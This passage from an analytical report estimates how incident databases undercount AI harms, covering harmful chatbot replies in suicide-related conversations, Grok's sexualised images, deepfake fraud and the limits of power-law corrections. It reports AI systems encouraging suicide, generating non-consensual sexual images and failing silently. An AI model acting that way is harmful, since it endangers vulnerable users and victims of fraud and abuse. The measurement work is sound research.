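1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Fill in the other months along straight lines.
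2. Keep 18% of them, the share who are in the United States.
3. Divide by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gives US users of all chatbots.
4. Multiply by 0.15%. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), this is the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Count one conversation per user per week.
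5. Multiply by the number of weeks in a month, about 4.35.
6. Multiply by the share of undesired replies, which they took to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

For January 2024, the first three steps give 140 million × 18% / 75%, or about 34 million US users. The table shows the remaining steps. The July 2025 user count comes from filling in the months as described above, and the other two counts come from the paper.

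| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million | 158 million | 243 million |
| Users with explicit signs, per week | 51,000 | 237,000 | 365,000 |
| Conversations in the month | 222,000 | 1,031,000 | 1,586,000 |
| Share of undesired replies | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations in the month | 133,000 | 619,000 | 127,000 |

Repeating this for all 24 months gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 3.9 million in 2025, which matches the published 2.4 million and 4 million. Conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to about 12 million. Exposure tripled while harm rose 1.7-fold, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.55 of its former level. The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7. Mengesha and colleagues label the trend "mitigating", meaning that use is growing while each use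 becomes less harmful.

The annual totals hide a sharp reversal in 2025. On these assumptions, harmful conversations peaked in July, fell to about 108,000 in October, and then began to rise again as use kept growing. Although 2025 had the higher annual total, there were fewer harmful conversations in December than in any month of 2024, and slightly fewer than in January 2024. The researchers warn that their method treats a spike and reversal as a steady change, but they don't mention that their own example contains one.

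### How far to trust the inputs

The share of undesired replies is the weakest input, because it comes from test conversations that OpenAI chose as likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI says that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If the share in ordinary conversations were a tenth as high, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The total would still rise 1.7-fold, provided that the tests overstated the share by the same factor in both cases.

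Evidence from real use supports part of the fall in that share. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% as it introduced new safeguards and an improved model, close to the estimate's fall from 20% to 8%. The earlier fall from 60% is less certain. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, found 52% fewer undesired answers, while the estimate assumes a drop of 87%. The two comparisons may have used different test cases. But if the share had fallen by only 52%, to 29%, the last three months of 2025 would have had about 1.3 million harmful conversations instead of 350,000. There were no figures for models older than GPT-4o.

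Dividing harm by exposure gives back the share of undesired replies we entered at step 6, so the improvement in harm per conversation is not a separate finding. If the 0.15% were wrong by a factor of two, harm and exposure would both change by that factor and their ratio would stay the same. The improvement depends only on one company's test scores, averaged over each year.

"Undesired" also covers more than harmful replies. OpenAI counts any reply that does not fully comply with its guidelines, so a kind reply that didn't mention a crisis line might count. Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

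The 0.15% could be too low or too high. It covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out vaguer hints and self-harm without suicidal intent, which the researchers' question includes. But detectors for rare events produce many false alarms. If 0.10% of users showed real signs and the detector found them all, wrongly flagging 0.05% of the others would raise the figure to 0.15%, and a third of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. It published them in October 2025, and applying them to January 2024 assumes that users were in distress as often then.

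The estimate of 243 million weekly users is probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that about 249 million US adults use the internet, so almost all of them would have to talk to a chatbot every week. Step 3 probably counts people more than once if they use several chatbots. In one survey the researchers cite, 72% of the people who had asked chatbots about health had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Google's Gemini, so at least 19% had used both. Double counting matters less if people in distress bring it up with each chatbot they use, because the final estimate is a number of conversations.

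Other chatbots may not resemble ChatGPT. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, is popular with teenagers, and offers characters that tend to agree with the user. Distress among users and bad replies could both be more common there than on ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too low.

Long conversations could also make the estimate too low, because the calculation applies the share of undesired replies only once to each conversation. If each reply had an 8% chance of being undesired, independently of the others, a conversation with ten replies would have a 57% chance of containing at least one. In practice, failures may cluster in long conversations. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in such conversations. By October 2025, it put reliability above 95% in a test on long conversations.

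The biggest of these problems is probably that the estimate uses hard test cases to represent ordinary conversations, so the true number may well be far below 4 million. But the estimate would have to be hundreds of thousands of times too high to match the cleaned database counts.

### Why the two numbers cannot be subtracted

The databases mostly record deaths, injuries and the lawsuits that follow, while the estimate of 4 million counts bad replies, most of which may have had no further effect. Subtracting the OECD monitor's 4 harms from 4 million therefore doesn't give the number of unreported harms, and dividing one number by the other doesn't show how complete the record is. The monitor may contain a large share of the deaths in which a chatbot played a part, or very few of them.

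A death also doesn't correspond to one conversation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes the case of a 14-year-old who talked to a Character.AI character for months before he died by suicide. A database counts one death, while the estimate would count him once for every week in which he showed explicit signs of suicidal intent and got an undesired reply. According to the study, no single message in such a relationship has to cross a safety threshold. If none did, the estimate might not count him at all.

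To estimate deaths from the number of harmful conversations, we would need to know the chance that such a conversation leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened. Nobody has measured this chance. With 4 million conversations, a chance of one in 100,000 would mean 40 deaths, and one in 10,000 would mean 400.

Friedman's method can't fill this gap. His curve stops at one casualty, and each fatal chatbot case in the databases involves only one or two deaths, so the curve covers almost no smaller incident sizes.

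We could force the two kinds of harm onto one scale by treating a harmful conversation as one hundred-thousandth of a death. If we generously assume that the OECD's three cases were all fatal and that the record missed none, extending a power law from them down to the size of a conversation gives 300,000 events with an exponent of 2.0 and 95 million with an exponent of 2.5. An exponent of about 2.2 would give the right answer of 4 million, but three cases are too few to determine the exponent. If we instead valued a conversation at one ten-thousandth of a death, the exponent would have to be about 2.5 to give the right answer.

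Gillespie's reporting formula has a different problem, because it depends only on the size of the harm. Two suicides are equally severe, but one may become national news because a parent found the chatbot conversations on a laptop, while nobody ever links the other to a chatbot.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

People who are already suicidal talk to chatbots, so some people who die by suicide will have talked to one beforehand, even if its replies made no difference. OpenAI makes the related point that emotional distress exists in every society, so a growing user base brings more of it into conversations. Suppose that 100 million people use chatbots and that 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a year regardless, which is 10,000 deaths. If 1% of those people had discussed their plans with a chatbot, 100 cases would look much like the ones in the databases even though chatbots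 had caused none of them.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* avoids causal claims for this kind of reason. It draws on news reports and other public accounts that vary in detail, and records only that a harm and a failure appeared in the same incident. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can tell, for a single interaction, whether psychological harm would have occurred without the AI. They call such harm a "standing condition", meaning it continues at a low level across a large population with no clear beginning or end.

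Their proposed remedy is to watch for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as financial firms do with fraud losses. This would avoid having to decide the cause of every case, though a change in who uses chatbots could still look like a change in the chatbot. (They also misread one of OpenAI's figures. They say that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but that figure covers only psychosis and mania. The 0.15% for suicidal planning is separate, although some users fall into both groups.)

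If a conversation shows a chatbot encouraging suicide, that is direct evidence of a dangerous reply, even though it can't show what would have happened without that reply. Uncertainty about the cause is a much stronger objection to adding up such cases and calling the total "deaths caused by AI".

Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. If 4 million of the 12 million conversations in 2025 went badly, the other 8 million got acceptable replies, some of which may have led people to seek help. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents. They don't estimate that harm, so their 4 million is a gross figure.

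### What lawsuits and companies add

Lawsuits have made more cases public in 2026. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three suits against the company, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Some plaintiffs are suing over harm they survived. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT deepened a man's delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

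The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and they reach court only if a survivor or relative knows about the conversations, blames the company and finds a lawyer. The number of suits can therefore rise because lawyers are looking for clients or because earlier cases made the news. We also can't learn much from that number about people who were badly affected but never injured, since they have less reason to sue.

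Companies are in a better position to see these conversations, but only if they look. OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI's human reviewers later could not keep up with the volume of disturbing messages.

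Another possible measure is the number of parental alerts, each of which marks a conversation that the system judged dangerous. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. If the testers are right, a low number of alerts would be very weak evidence that few teenagers are in danger.

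Other companies' figures are hard to combine with OpenAI's. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000. That category overlaps with suicidal distress but isn't the same, so we can't use this figure to replace the assumption that all chatbots resemble ChatGPT.

Better data on ChatGPT may already exist. To calculate a 65% reduction in undesired replies, OpenAI had to estimate how common they were before and after the change, but it published only the reduction. Outside clinicians could also rate a random sample of real conversations in which users showed suicidal intent. With 1,000 conversations and a true share of 8%, the sampling error would be less than two percentage points either way. OpenAI has since changed its models again (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize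 context in sensitive conversations*, 2026), so the clinicians would need to repeat the ratings after each major update.

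## Deepfake fraud and sexual images: many small harms from one source

A fault shared by 13 robotaxis can be counted as one event or 13, but for sexual images made with AI, the choice can be between one event and millions. In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, let users make sexualised images of real women and children. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. At that rate, Grok made more images in 15 minutes than AIID has incidents in total, yet AIID has one entry for all the images.

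The estimate is a count of images, not victims. One user might make ten images of the same woman, and some images may not show a real person. Gomez and colleagues describe all 6,700 as non-consensual, but *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) calls them only "sexualized". Multiplying the peak rate by the hours the feature was available would also overestimate the total, because the peak is higher than the average.

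### One incident, forty or eight hundred

AIID's editors combine news reports about the same event into one entry. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they sometimes also combine several related events if journalists cover them as a single story. The number of entries therefore depends partly on how journalists group events.

Suppose a list has nine incidents of sexual deepfakes, with 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 20, 25, 32 and 60 victims. It also covers an app whose users made images of 800 people, 20 in each of 40 schools, which brings the total to 1,000 victims. An editor could enter the app as one incident, as 40 (one per school) or as 800 (one per victim).

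We can apply Friedman's correction to each version of the list, extending the curve from a cut-off of ten victims down to one.

| How the editor enters the app | Incidents with 10 or more victims | Exponent | Small incidents to add | Victims to add | Estimated total victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 10 | 1.95 | 130 | 240 | 1,240 |
| One incident per school | 49 | 2.37 | 2,000 | 3,100 | 4,100 |
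| One incident per victim | 9 | 2.47 | −310 | −70 | 930 |

The harm is the same in every row, but the apparent gap ranges from 3,100 missing victims to a negative number. Splitting the app by school gives the curve more large incidents to start from and a higher exponent, and both raise the predicted number of small incidents. Splitting it by victim adds 800 small incidents to the list, more than the curve predicts, so the apparent gap is negative. Ten incidents are far too few for a real fit, but a longer list would have the same problem if its editors had to choose how to split incidents like this one.

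The correction estimates how many events nobody recorded, so an event should be whatever people record or miss as a whole. The app is one event if a journalist who discovers it will learn about all 40 schools, but 40 events if each school's case comes out separately in a local newspaper. By this rule, Grok's images are one event, which AIID recorded. But the entry must then include the number of victims, and a large error in that number could matter more than all the small incidents missing from the database.

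A severity score doesn't supply that number. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 and that the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5. But when they used a scale with numerical limits, the pattern scored 3 in several categories and didn't reach 4 in any. The scale had no good way to record distress or loss of dignity, and no way to combine scores across categories.

Combining incidents by their source also requires knowing the source. Booth reports that the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023. News stories about a scam often name the social network where it spread but not the software that made the fake video, so two scams made with the same program can look unrelated.

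### Voice clones and deepfake investment scams

Fraud has a more obvious unit than sexual images, since we can count each person who lost money. Mengesha and colleagues tried to do this for scams that use a cloned voice to impersonate someone the victim trusts. They found 11 matching AIID entries for 2022 and 2023, covering 334 to 47,136 victims, and 101 entries for 2024 and 2025, covering 20,918 to 4 million victims.

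They measured exposure as the number of US adults whom a scammer could reach by phone, about 257 million, which hardly changed. They classified voice-clone fraud as "escalating", meaning that harm per exposed person was rising. They also cite a 9% rise in reported losses to impostor scams of every kind from 2023 to 2024, but this is weak support for a ninefold rise in entries. Scammers may have switched from ordinary calls to cloned voices, but journalists may also have become more interested in the topic.

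Mengesha and colleagues analysed deepfake investment scams twice, using the same AIID matches (13 for 2024 and 21 for 2025), and reached different conclusions. In one analysis, they again measured exposure as the number of people scammers could reach, this time online, and concluded that the scams were escalating.

For deepfake investment scams aimed at Americans, exposure is the number of attempts, including those that fail. Nobody has a good count of these. Security companies report steep increases in deepfakes, such as a fourfold rise in worldwide detections from 2023 to 2024, but their figures don't isolate these scams. Harm and exposure were probably both rising, but the researchers couldn't tell which was rising faster, so they labeled the scams "unclassifiable". Their best guess was that attempts were rising faster, which would mean each attempt was becoming less likely to succeed.

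Dividing by the population shows whether an average American is more likely to lose money, while dividing by attempts shows whether each attempt is more dangerous. If the researchers had measured exposure to voice-clone fraud by the number of calls with cloned voices, they would probably have had to call this fraud unclassifiable too.

They also looked at investment fraud complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received about 48,000 in 2024, with losses of $6.57 billion, and about 73,000 in 2025, with losses of $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints (6%) mentioned AI, and these accounted for $632 million (7%) of that year's losses.

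The true share could be much higher, because victims mention AI only if they notice it. A victim of a convincing deepfake may still believe that a real celebrity recommended the investment. The FBI also associates fake media with "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds trust before proposing a cryptocurrency investment. About 62,000 of the 2025 complaints involved this scam, but many of those scammers may not have used a deepfake.

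### How many victims complain

To estimate the number of victims from the number of complaints, Mengesha and colleagues used a complaint rate from Anderson (2021), *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* Anderson analysed surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of fraud victims had complained to someone outside their family and friends, mostly to the seller or a company that handled the payment. Only 4.8% had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes complaints about companies.

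Dividing by 4.8% multiplies the number of complaints by about 20. On that basis, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that deepfake pig butchering had about 1.24 million victims in 2025. Counting only the 4,400 investment complaints that mention AI would give about 92,000 victims. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the complaints involved a deepfake.

The 4.8% rate also may not apply to FBI data, because it includes complaints to local police and Better Business Bureaus. Less than 1% of victims complained to any state or federal agency, and at that rate the multiplier would be over 100. But Anderson found that the rate varied with the kind of fraud, from under 1% for fake weight-loss products to around 20% for debt-relief scams. People who lose their savings may well complain more often than people who buy a fake weight-loss product.

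Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, provides better evidence because he measures the reporting probability directly. He studied nine companies that had faced legal action over consumer fraud. The companies' customer databases showed who the victims were, so he could compare those victims with the complaints that authorities had received.

| Average loss per victim | Companies | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
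|---|---|---|---|
| About $30 to $110 | 5 | 15.4 million | 0.35 to 7.3 |
| About $500 to $8,000 | 4 | 22,500 | 28 to 144 |

When the cases in each row are combined, about one victim in 1,900 complained after a small loss and about one in 21 after a large one. But the complaint rate does not rise steadily with the size of the loss. A scam in which impostors persuaded people to transfer money, with an average loss of about $500, drew 109 complaints per 1,000 victims, while one that sold business opportunities, with an average loss of about $2,200, drew 28. The kind of fraud therefore probably matters as well.

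Raval's selection of cases exaggerates the contrast because he included only companies with at least 150 complaints. The scam with the highest complaint rate had 1,801 victims, so it would have been excluded if fewer than 83 per 1,000 had complained. A scam with 12 million victims could qualify with a rate thousands of times lower. The large-loss scams in the study all had few victims, so similar scams that drew hardly any complaints would have been left out. The gap between the two groups is so wide that it is probably still real, but nine cases are too few to show the shape of the curve that relates loss to reporting.

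Reporting also depends on who the victims are. After accounting for where victims lived, Raval found that the complaint rate was 61% lower in an area where all the residents were Black than in one where none were. He proposes giving more weight to complaints from areas where victims complain less, the reweighting described at the start of this report. In heavily Black areas, people complained only slightly more often than elsewhere, but after reweighting, the estimated rate of fraud was more than three times as high. A correction based only on the size of the loss would miss this difference.

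### What the official loss figures can support

The FBI recorded $893 million in reported losses from AI-enabled fraud for 2025, the first year it tracked AI in complaints. Investment scams made up 71% of the losses, while "distress scams", in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, made up only about $5 million. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts older adults' share at $352 million.

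The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true loss from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the reported figure. The multiplier is based on a 14% reporting rate from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, which the group adopted in *The Scam Economy* (2026). Anderson's 4.8% reporting rate would instead give $18.6 billion. The $6.3 billion probably overlaps with the group's estimate of $80.7 billion for fraud involving cryptocurrency, so adding the two would count some losses twice.

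Dividing reported losses by the share of victims who complain can greatly overestimate the total if people with larger losses complain more often. Suppose 100,000 people lose $50 each and one in 2,000 complains, while 1,000 people lose $5,000 each and one in 20 complains. The true loss is $10 million. Each group files 50 complaints, and the reported losses total $252,500. About 0.1% of all victims complained, and dividing by that rate gives $255 million, over 25 times too much. Dividing each group's reported losses by its own complaint rate gives the right total.

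The FTC's estimates for older adults show how wide the uncertainty can be. Older adults reported about $2.4 billion in losses for 2024, but the FTC puts the true cost at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. Different assumptions about how often people report large losses could easily produce a range that wide. The FTC also notes a big increase in reports of losses over $100,000, and a single reporting rate taken from surveys of ordinary consumer fraud may be far too low for those losses.

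### Adjusting for public attention

A surge in reported deepfake incidents could mean that people are making more harmful deepfakes or that journalists are writing about more of them. Abraham and colleagues, who also compared the robotaxi records discussed above, tried to separate these explanations for 296 deepfake incidents in AIID from March 2017 to September 2025.

They had no equivalent of miles driven, so they used the popularity of software. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, lets users mark projects with a star. The researchers added up the stars for eight face-swapping and voice-cloning programs, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for programs going out of date. To measure public attention, they used worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". They also raised the counts for the last four months to allow for late reports, then fitted this equation:

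log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + c × time² + d × search interest + log(exposure)

The last term means that doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of incidents. The estimate of d implies that, all else being equal, a month with search interest one standard deviation higher has 1.88 times as many incidents. That is a large effect, but the data are also compatible with no effect (p = 0.12, 95% range about 0.85 to 4.2).

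The researchers then compared each month's actual number of incidents with the expected number and called the difference "excess risk". They found a break in March 2022, after which the excess stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The raw counts didn't surge until 2023, so the researchers argue that the adjustment revealed the change a year earlier.

However, public attention may rise because harm has risen. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift caused a spike in public interest. Suppose a typical month has ten reported incidents, and a month with search interest one standard deviation higher has 19. The model predicts about 19 for that month, so the excess is close to zero. The result would be the same whether journalists had found nine more of the incidents that happen in a typical month, or people had made more deepfakes and the public had searched for news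 about them. In the second case, the adjustment would have removed real harm from the estimate. Abraham and colleagues accept that no adjustment can fully separate the two cases.

The time terms cause a similar problem. They let the expected number of incidents follow a smooth curve, so if deepfake harm had grown along that curve, the excess would be near zero throughout. The excess therefore doesn't measure harm per unit of exposure, and a break in it shows only that the counts departed from the fitted trend.

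The date of the break is also uncertain. In the researchers' own checks, it moved to February 2022 or September 2021. They link the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but elsewhere they say Roop triggered a surge in 2023. The five years before the break contain fewer than 20 incidents, so a handful more or fewer could change the result. The researchers also compare the three months before TikTok's August 2020 policy change with the three months after, and report that risk fell significantly. At the rate of incidents in those years, a three-month window would contain about one.

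A more detailed version of the analysis divides the period into five parts instead of three. From February to September 2025, AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any part, yet the excess was back to about its historical average. The researchers say this could mean that risk had returned to normal or only that their measure of exposure had grown faster than the incidents. GitHub stars can't show which explanation is right, because they measure how many programmers liked a program, not how many fakes were made with it. Stars may also rise when a program gets into the news.

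The eight programs don't include Grok, whose users needed no software from GitHub. The model also gives every incident the same weight, so extending Abraham and colleagues' series to January 2026 would add only one incident for all of Grok's images. Weighting each incident by its number of images would instead make that one entry outweigh nearly everything else in the series.

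## Whether the war corrections hold when reporting depends on visibility

Friedman and Gillespie both estimated the missing battles from the recorded ones. This works only if larger events are more likely to be recorded, the largest are almost certain to be recorded, and the true sizes follow a curve whose form we know.

| What the corrections need | War records | AI incident records |
|---|---|---|
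| Larger events are more likely to enter the record | Yes. In Iraq, press reports covered far more of the big incidents in the army's logs than of the single killings | Probably true of robotaxi crashes and roughly true of fraud complaints, but doubtful for harm spread thinly over many people |
| The largest events almost all enter it | Plausible for battles, less so for massacres away from the army | Plausible for fatal robotaxi crashes, unlikely for slow harms such as biased credit scoring |
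| We know the form of the severity curve | Power laws fit many conflicts, though a lognormal often fits about as well | Unknown, since most entries have a severity score and no count of harm |

Both corrections assume that the chance of a harm being reported depends only on its size. If it also depends on visibility, the reporting probability at each size is an average over events of different visibility. Suppose half of the harms with ten victims happen in public and have an 80% chance of being reported, while the other half happen in private and have a 2% chance. The average is 41%. Now suppose only a tenth of the harms with a hundred victims happen in public, and the chances at this size are 100% in public and 5% in private. The average is then 14.5%. Larger harms are more likely to be reported in either setting, but the average falls because most of them happen in private.

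What the corrections recover depends on how this average changes with size.

### Equal visibility at every size

Suppose that only one AI harm in five, whatever its size, leaves enough evidence for anyone to trace it to AI. The reporting probability then levels off at 20% for the largest events instead of 100%. The recorded curve has the same shape and exponent as it would if every large event were recorded, so both corrections fill in the right proportion of small events, but the total they give is a fifth of the true one. Friedman would have the same problem if his lists lacked half of the large battles, and a longer list of the same kind would not solve it.

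Understated sizes have a similar effect. A news story about a faulty program may mention three victims when there were three hundred. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (2015) describes how the physicists Parnell and Jupp handled this problem for small bursts of heat in the sun's outer atmosphere. They treated each observed energy as a random fraction of the true one. If the fraction doesn't depend on size, the exponent for large events stays the same, and the observed total is about the true total multiplied by the average fraction. Correcting the total requires some outside knowledge of how large the fractions are.

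Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals because stable biases cancel out, but the bias in AI incident records may well be changing. Trout and colleagues say that public interest in AI brings more reports into AIID, while individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect the loss of coverage heavily outweighs the extra interest, though they don't measure either.

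### A kind of harm that never enters the record

Suppose accidents caused 1,000 units of harm, 600 of them recorded, and a slow harm such as emotional dependency caused 3,000, none of them recorded. A perfect correction for the accidents would raise the estimate from 600 to 1,000, or from 15% to 25% of the total harm. Every test of the correction on accidents would show that it had worked.

Unreported incidents can also involve the same types of harm as reported ones, but in another country or at a less famous company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI has more incidents in that study than any company that files with the regulator, except Google's parent Alphabet. That could be because many people use its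 products or because journalists often write about them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* has no data on the countries where its child-related incidents happened, so it can't show which regions are missing, and it cautions against treating its figures as global.

A few cases from a mostly hidden group may still get into the news. An analyst who sees three such cases next to 300 car crashes could easily conclude that this kind of harm is rare, when the count is low only because each case is a thousand times less likely to be reported than a crash.

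### When the largest harms are the quiet ones

The war corrections perform worst when large harms tend to be diffuse and small ones sudden. Suppose there are 1,110 sudden harms with severities of 1, 10 and 100, and 20 diffuse harms with a severity of 1,000. The record contains a tenth of the harms with a severity of 1, half of those with a severity of 10, all of those with a severity of 100, and one of the 20 diffuse harms.

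| Severity | True events | Recorded events | Events after correction | True harm | Harm after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,130 | 161 | 1,111 | 23,000 | 4,000 |

The second-largest size has ten recorded events and the largest has one, so the count falls tenfold from one size to the next. Extending that pattern downwards gives 100 events with a severity of 10 and 1,000 with a severity of 1, which matches the true counts. The correction accounts for every missing small event, but the estimated total harm is still less than a fifth of the true total. All of the missing harm is in the largest events, which the method assumes were fully recorded.

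The bank-loss model has the same weakness. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues gave each loss a hidden threshold that it must exceed to become public, and assumed that the thresholds are independent of the size of the losses. A billion-dollar loss is then no more likely to have a high threshold than a small one. Diffuse AI harms would break this assumption, because the events with the most victims would also tend to have the highest thresholds.

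A British example shows how long a large harm can stay hidden. From 1999, errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, explains that the people checking the accounts took the system's figures as true, so the failure went undetected for years. Each prosecution was a visible event, but nobody could count them as one harm until someone had traced them to the software. (Horizon was accounting software and not AI in the usual sense, although Bajaj includes it among AI failures.)

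### Severe failures that set off no alarm

Bajaj's study also offers some direct evidence on visibility. It covers 36 failures from court documents, regulators' filings, academic papers, company post-mortems and the press. Bajaj calls 19 of them (53%) silent because no monitoring alert went off and people found out through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

| Kind of failure | Failures | Silent |
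|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Integration, such as a chatbot drawing on outdated documents | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation, where the test or monitor itself is broken | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure, such as a server running out of memory | 4 | 0 |
| Drift, where a model's behaviour changes without notice | 4 | 2 |

In one of the drift cases, from March 2023, developers using GPT-4 noticed that it followed instructions differently. Their forum posts revealed the change after about a week.

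Evaluation failures are silent by definition in this scheme. Without them, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

Bajaj rates 29 of the 36 failures (81%) as critical or high in severity. Even if all seven less severe failures were silent, at least 12 of the 19 silent failures must have been critical or high. So a failure can be severe without setting off an alarm, which counts against assuming that the worst AI failures are the easiest to detect.

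The 53% is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI failures that nobody notices. All 36 failures eventually came to light, so the study leaves out the most deeply hidden ones and may understate how common silent failures are. But a failure that triggers an alert and gets fixed within the hour seldom ends up in court, which would make the 53% too high. Bajaj also decided alone which failures were silent. A second engineer checked 20 incidents and agreed on the kind of failure every time, but did not check whether the failures were silent.

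### A perfect power law with the wrong exponent

In the examples so far, an analyst might at least suspect that something was missing. Reporting can also distort a record without leaving any sign. Suppose that harms follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5 from size 1 upwards, and that the chance of recording a harm of size s is

w(s) = √(s / 1,000), up to a maximum of 1

Differences in visibility could produce this rule. If each event becomes public once its size passes its own hidden threshold, the rule implies that a quarter of the thresholds are below about 63, half are below 250, and none is above 1,000.

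Below size 1,000, the recorded frequency is proportional to s^(−2.5) × s^(0.5) = s^(−2), which is another power law, with an exponent of 2.0. In general, if the reporting probability rises in proportion to s^k, the recorded exponent is lower than the true one by k.

We can calculate how much the record contains. The share of events is

(1.5 / √1,000) × (1 − 1/1,000) + 1,000^(−1.5) = 0.047

The first part covers events below 1,000 and the second covers the rest, all of which enter the record. The mean severity is 3, and the recorded harm per true event is

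(1.5 / √1,000) × ln(1,000) + 3 / √1,000 = 0.328 + 0.095 = 0.423

The record therefore contains 4.7% of the events and 0.423/3, or 14%, of the harm.

With 30,000 true events, it would have about 1,420 entries, roughly as many as AIID. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Size | True events | Recorded events | True harm | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 29,051 | 1,281 | 61,540 | 3,277 |
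| 10 to 100 | 919 | 128 | 19,460 | 3,277 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 29 | 13 | 6,154 | 3,277 |
| Over 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,846 | 2,846 |
| All | 30,000 | 1,422 | 90,000 | 12,676 |

The recorded counts fall tenfold from each band to the next, as expected for an exponent of 2.0, so the record shows no shortage of small events. Friedman's search would normally put the cut-off at or near the smallest size, and his method would then add almost nothing to the recorded 12,676. If chance irregularities pushed the cut-off higher, he would extend a curve with an exponent of 2.0 down to the smaller sizes and estimate about as many small events as the record already has.

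The fit would also look precise. With 1,420 events, the exponent has a standard error of about 0.03, which would seem to rule out the true value of 2.5. The plausibility test would not detect the error, because the record does follow a power law over almost its whole range.

The fitted curve is wrong only above size 1,000, where reporting is complete and the recorded exponent changes to 2.5. By Newman's rule for cumulative curves, a true exponent of 2.5 gives 30,000 × 1,000^(−1.5), or 0.95, events above that size, while the fitted curve predicts 1.4. The difference is too small to notice in a record of this length, and the bend would stand out clearly only after tens of thousands of recorded events.

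Three quarters of the missing harm comes from events smaller than 10. The war corrections are meant to find these missing events, but they detect them only when the record has fewer events of that size than the curve predicts.

### How Gillespie's model would read the same record

Several very different settings of Gillespie's model fit this record, even though he estimated the exponent and the reporting probability together. The table shows three of them. It leaves out his allowance for miscounting and rounding, and it lets sizes take any value.

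| Setting | Alpha | Chance of recording size 1 | Recorded events, 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the record really arose | 2.5 | 3% | 1,281 | 128 | 13 | 0.9 | 90,000 |
| Complete recording | 2.0 | 100% | 1,280 | 128 | 13 | 1.4 | 12,700 |
| Lambda 0.3, mu 0.03 | 2.27 | 26% | 1,271 | 138 | 13 | 0.7 | 21,500 |
| Lambda 0.001, mu 0.001 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 1,284 | 127 | 11 | 0.6 | 1,430,000 |

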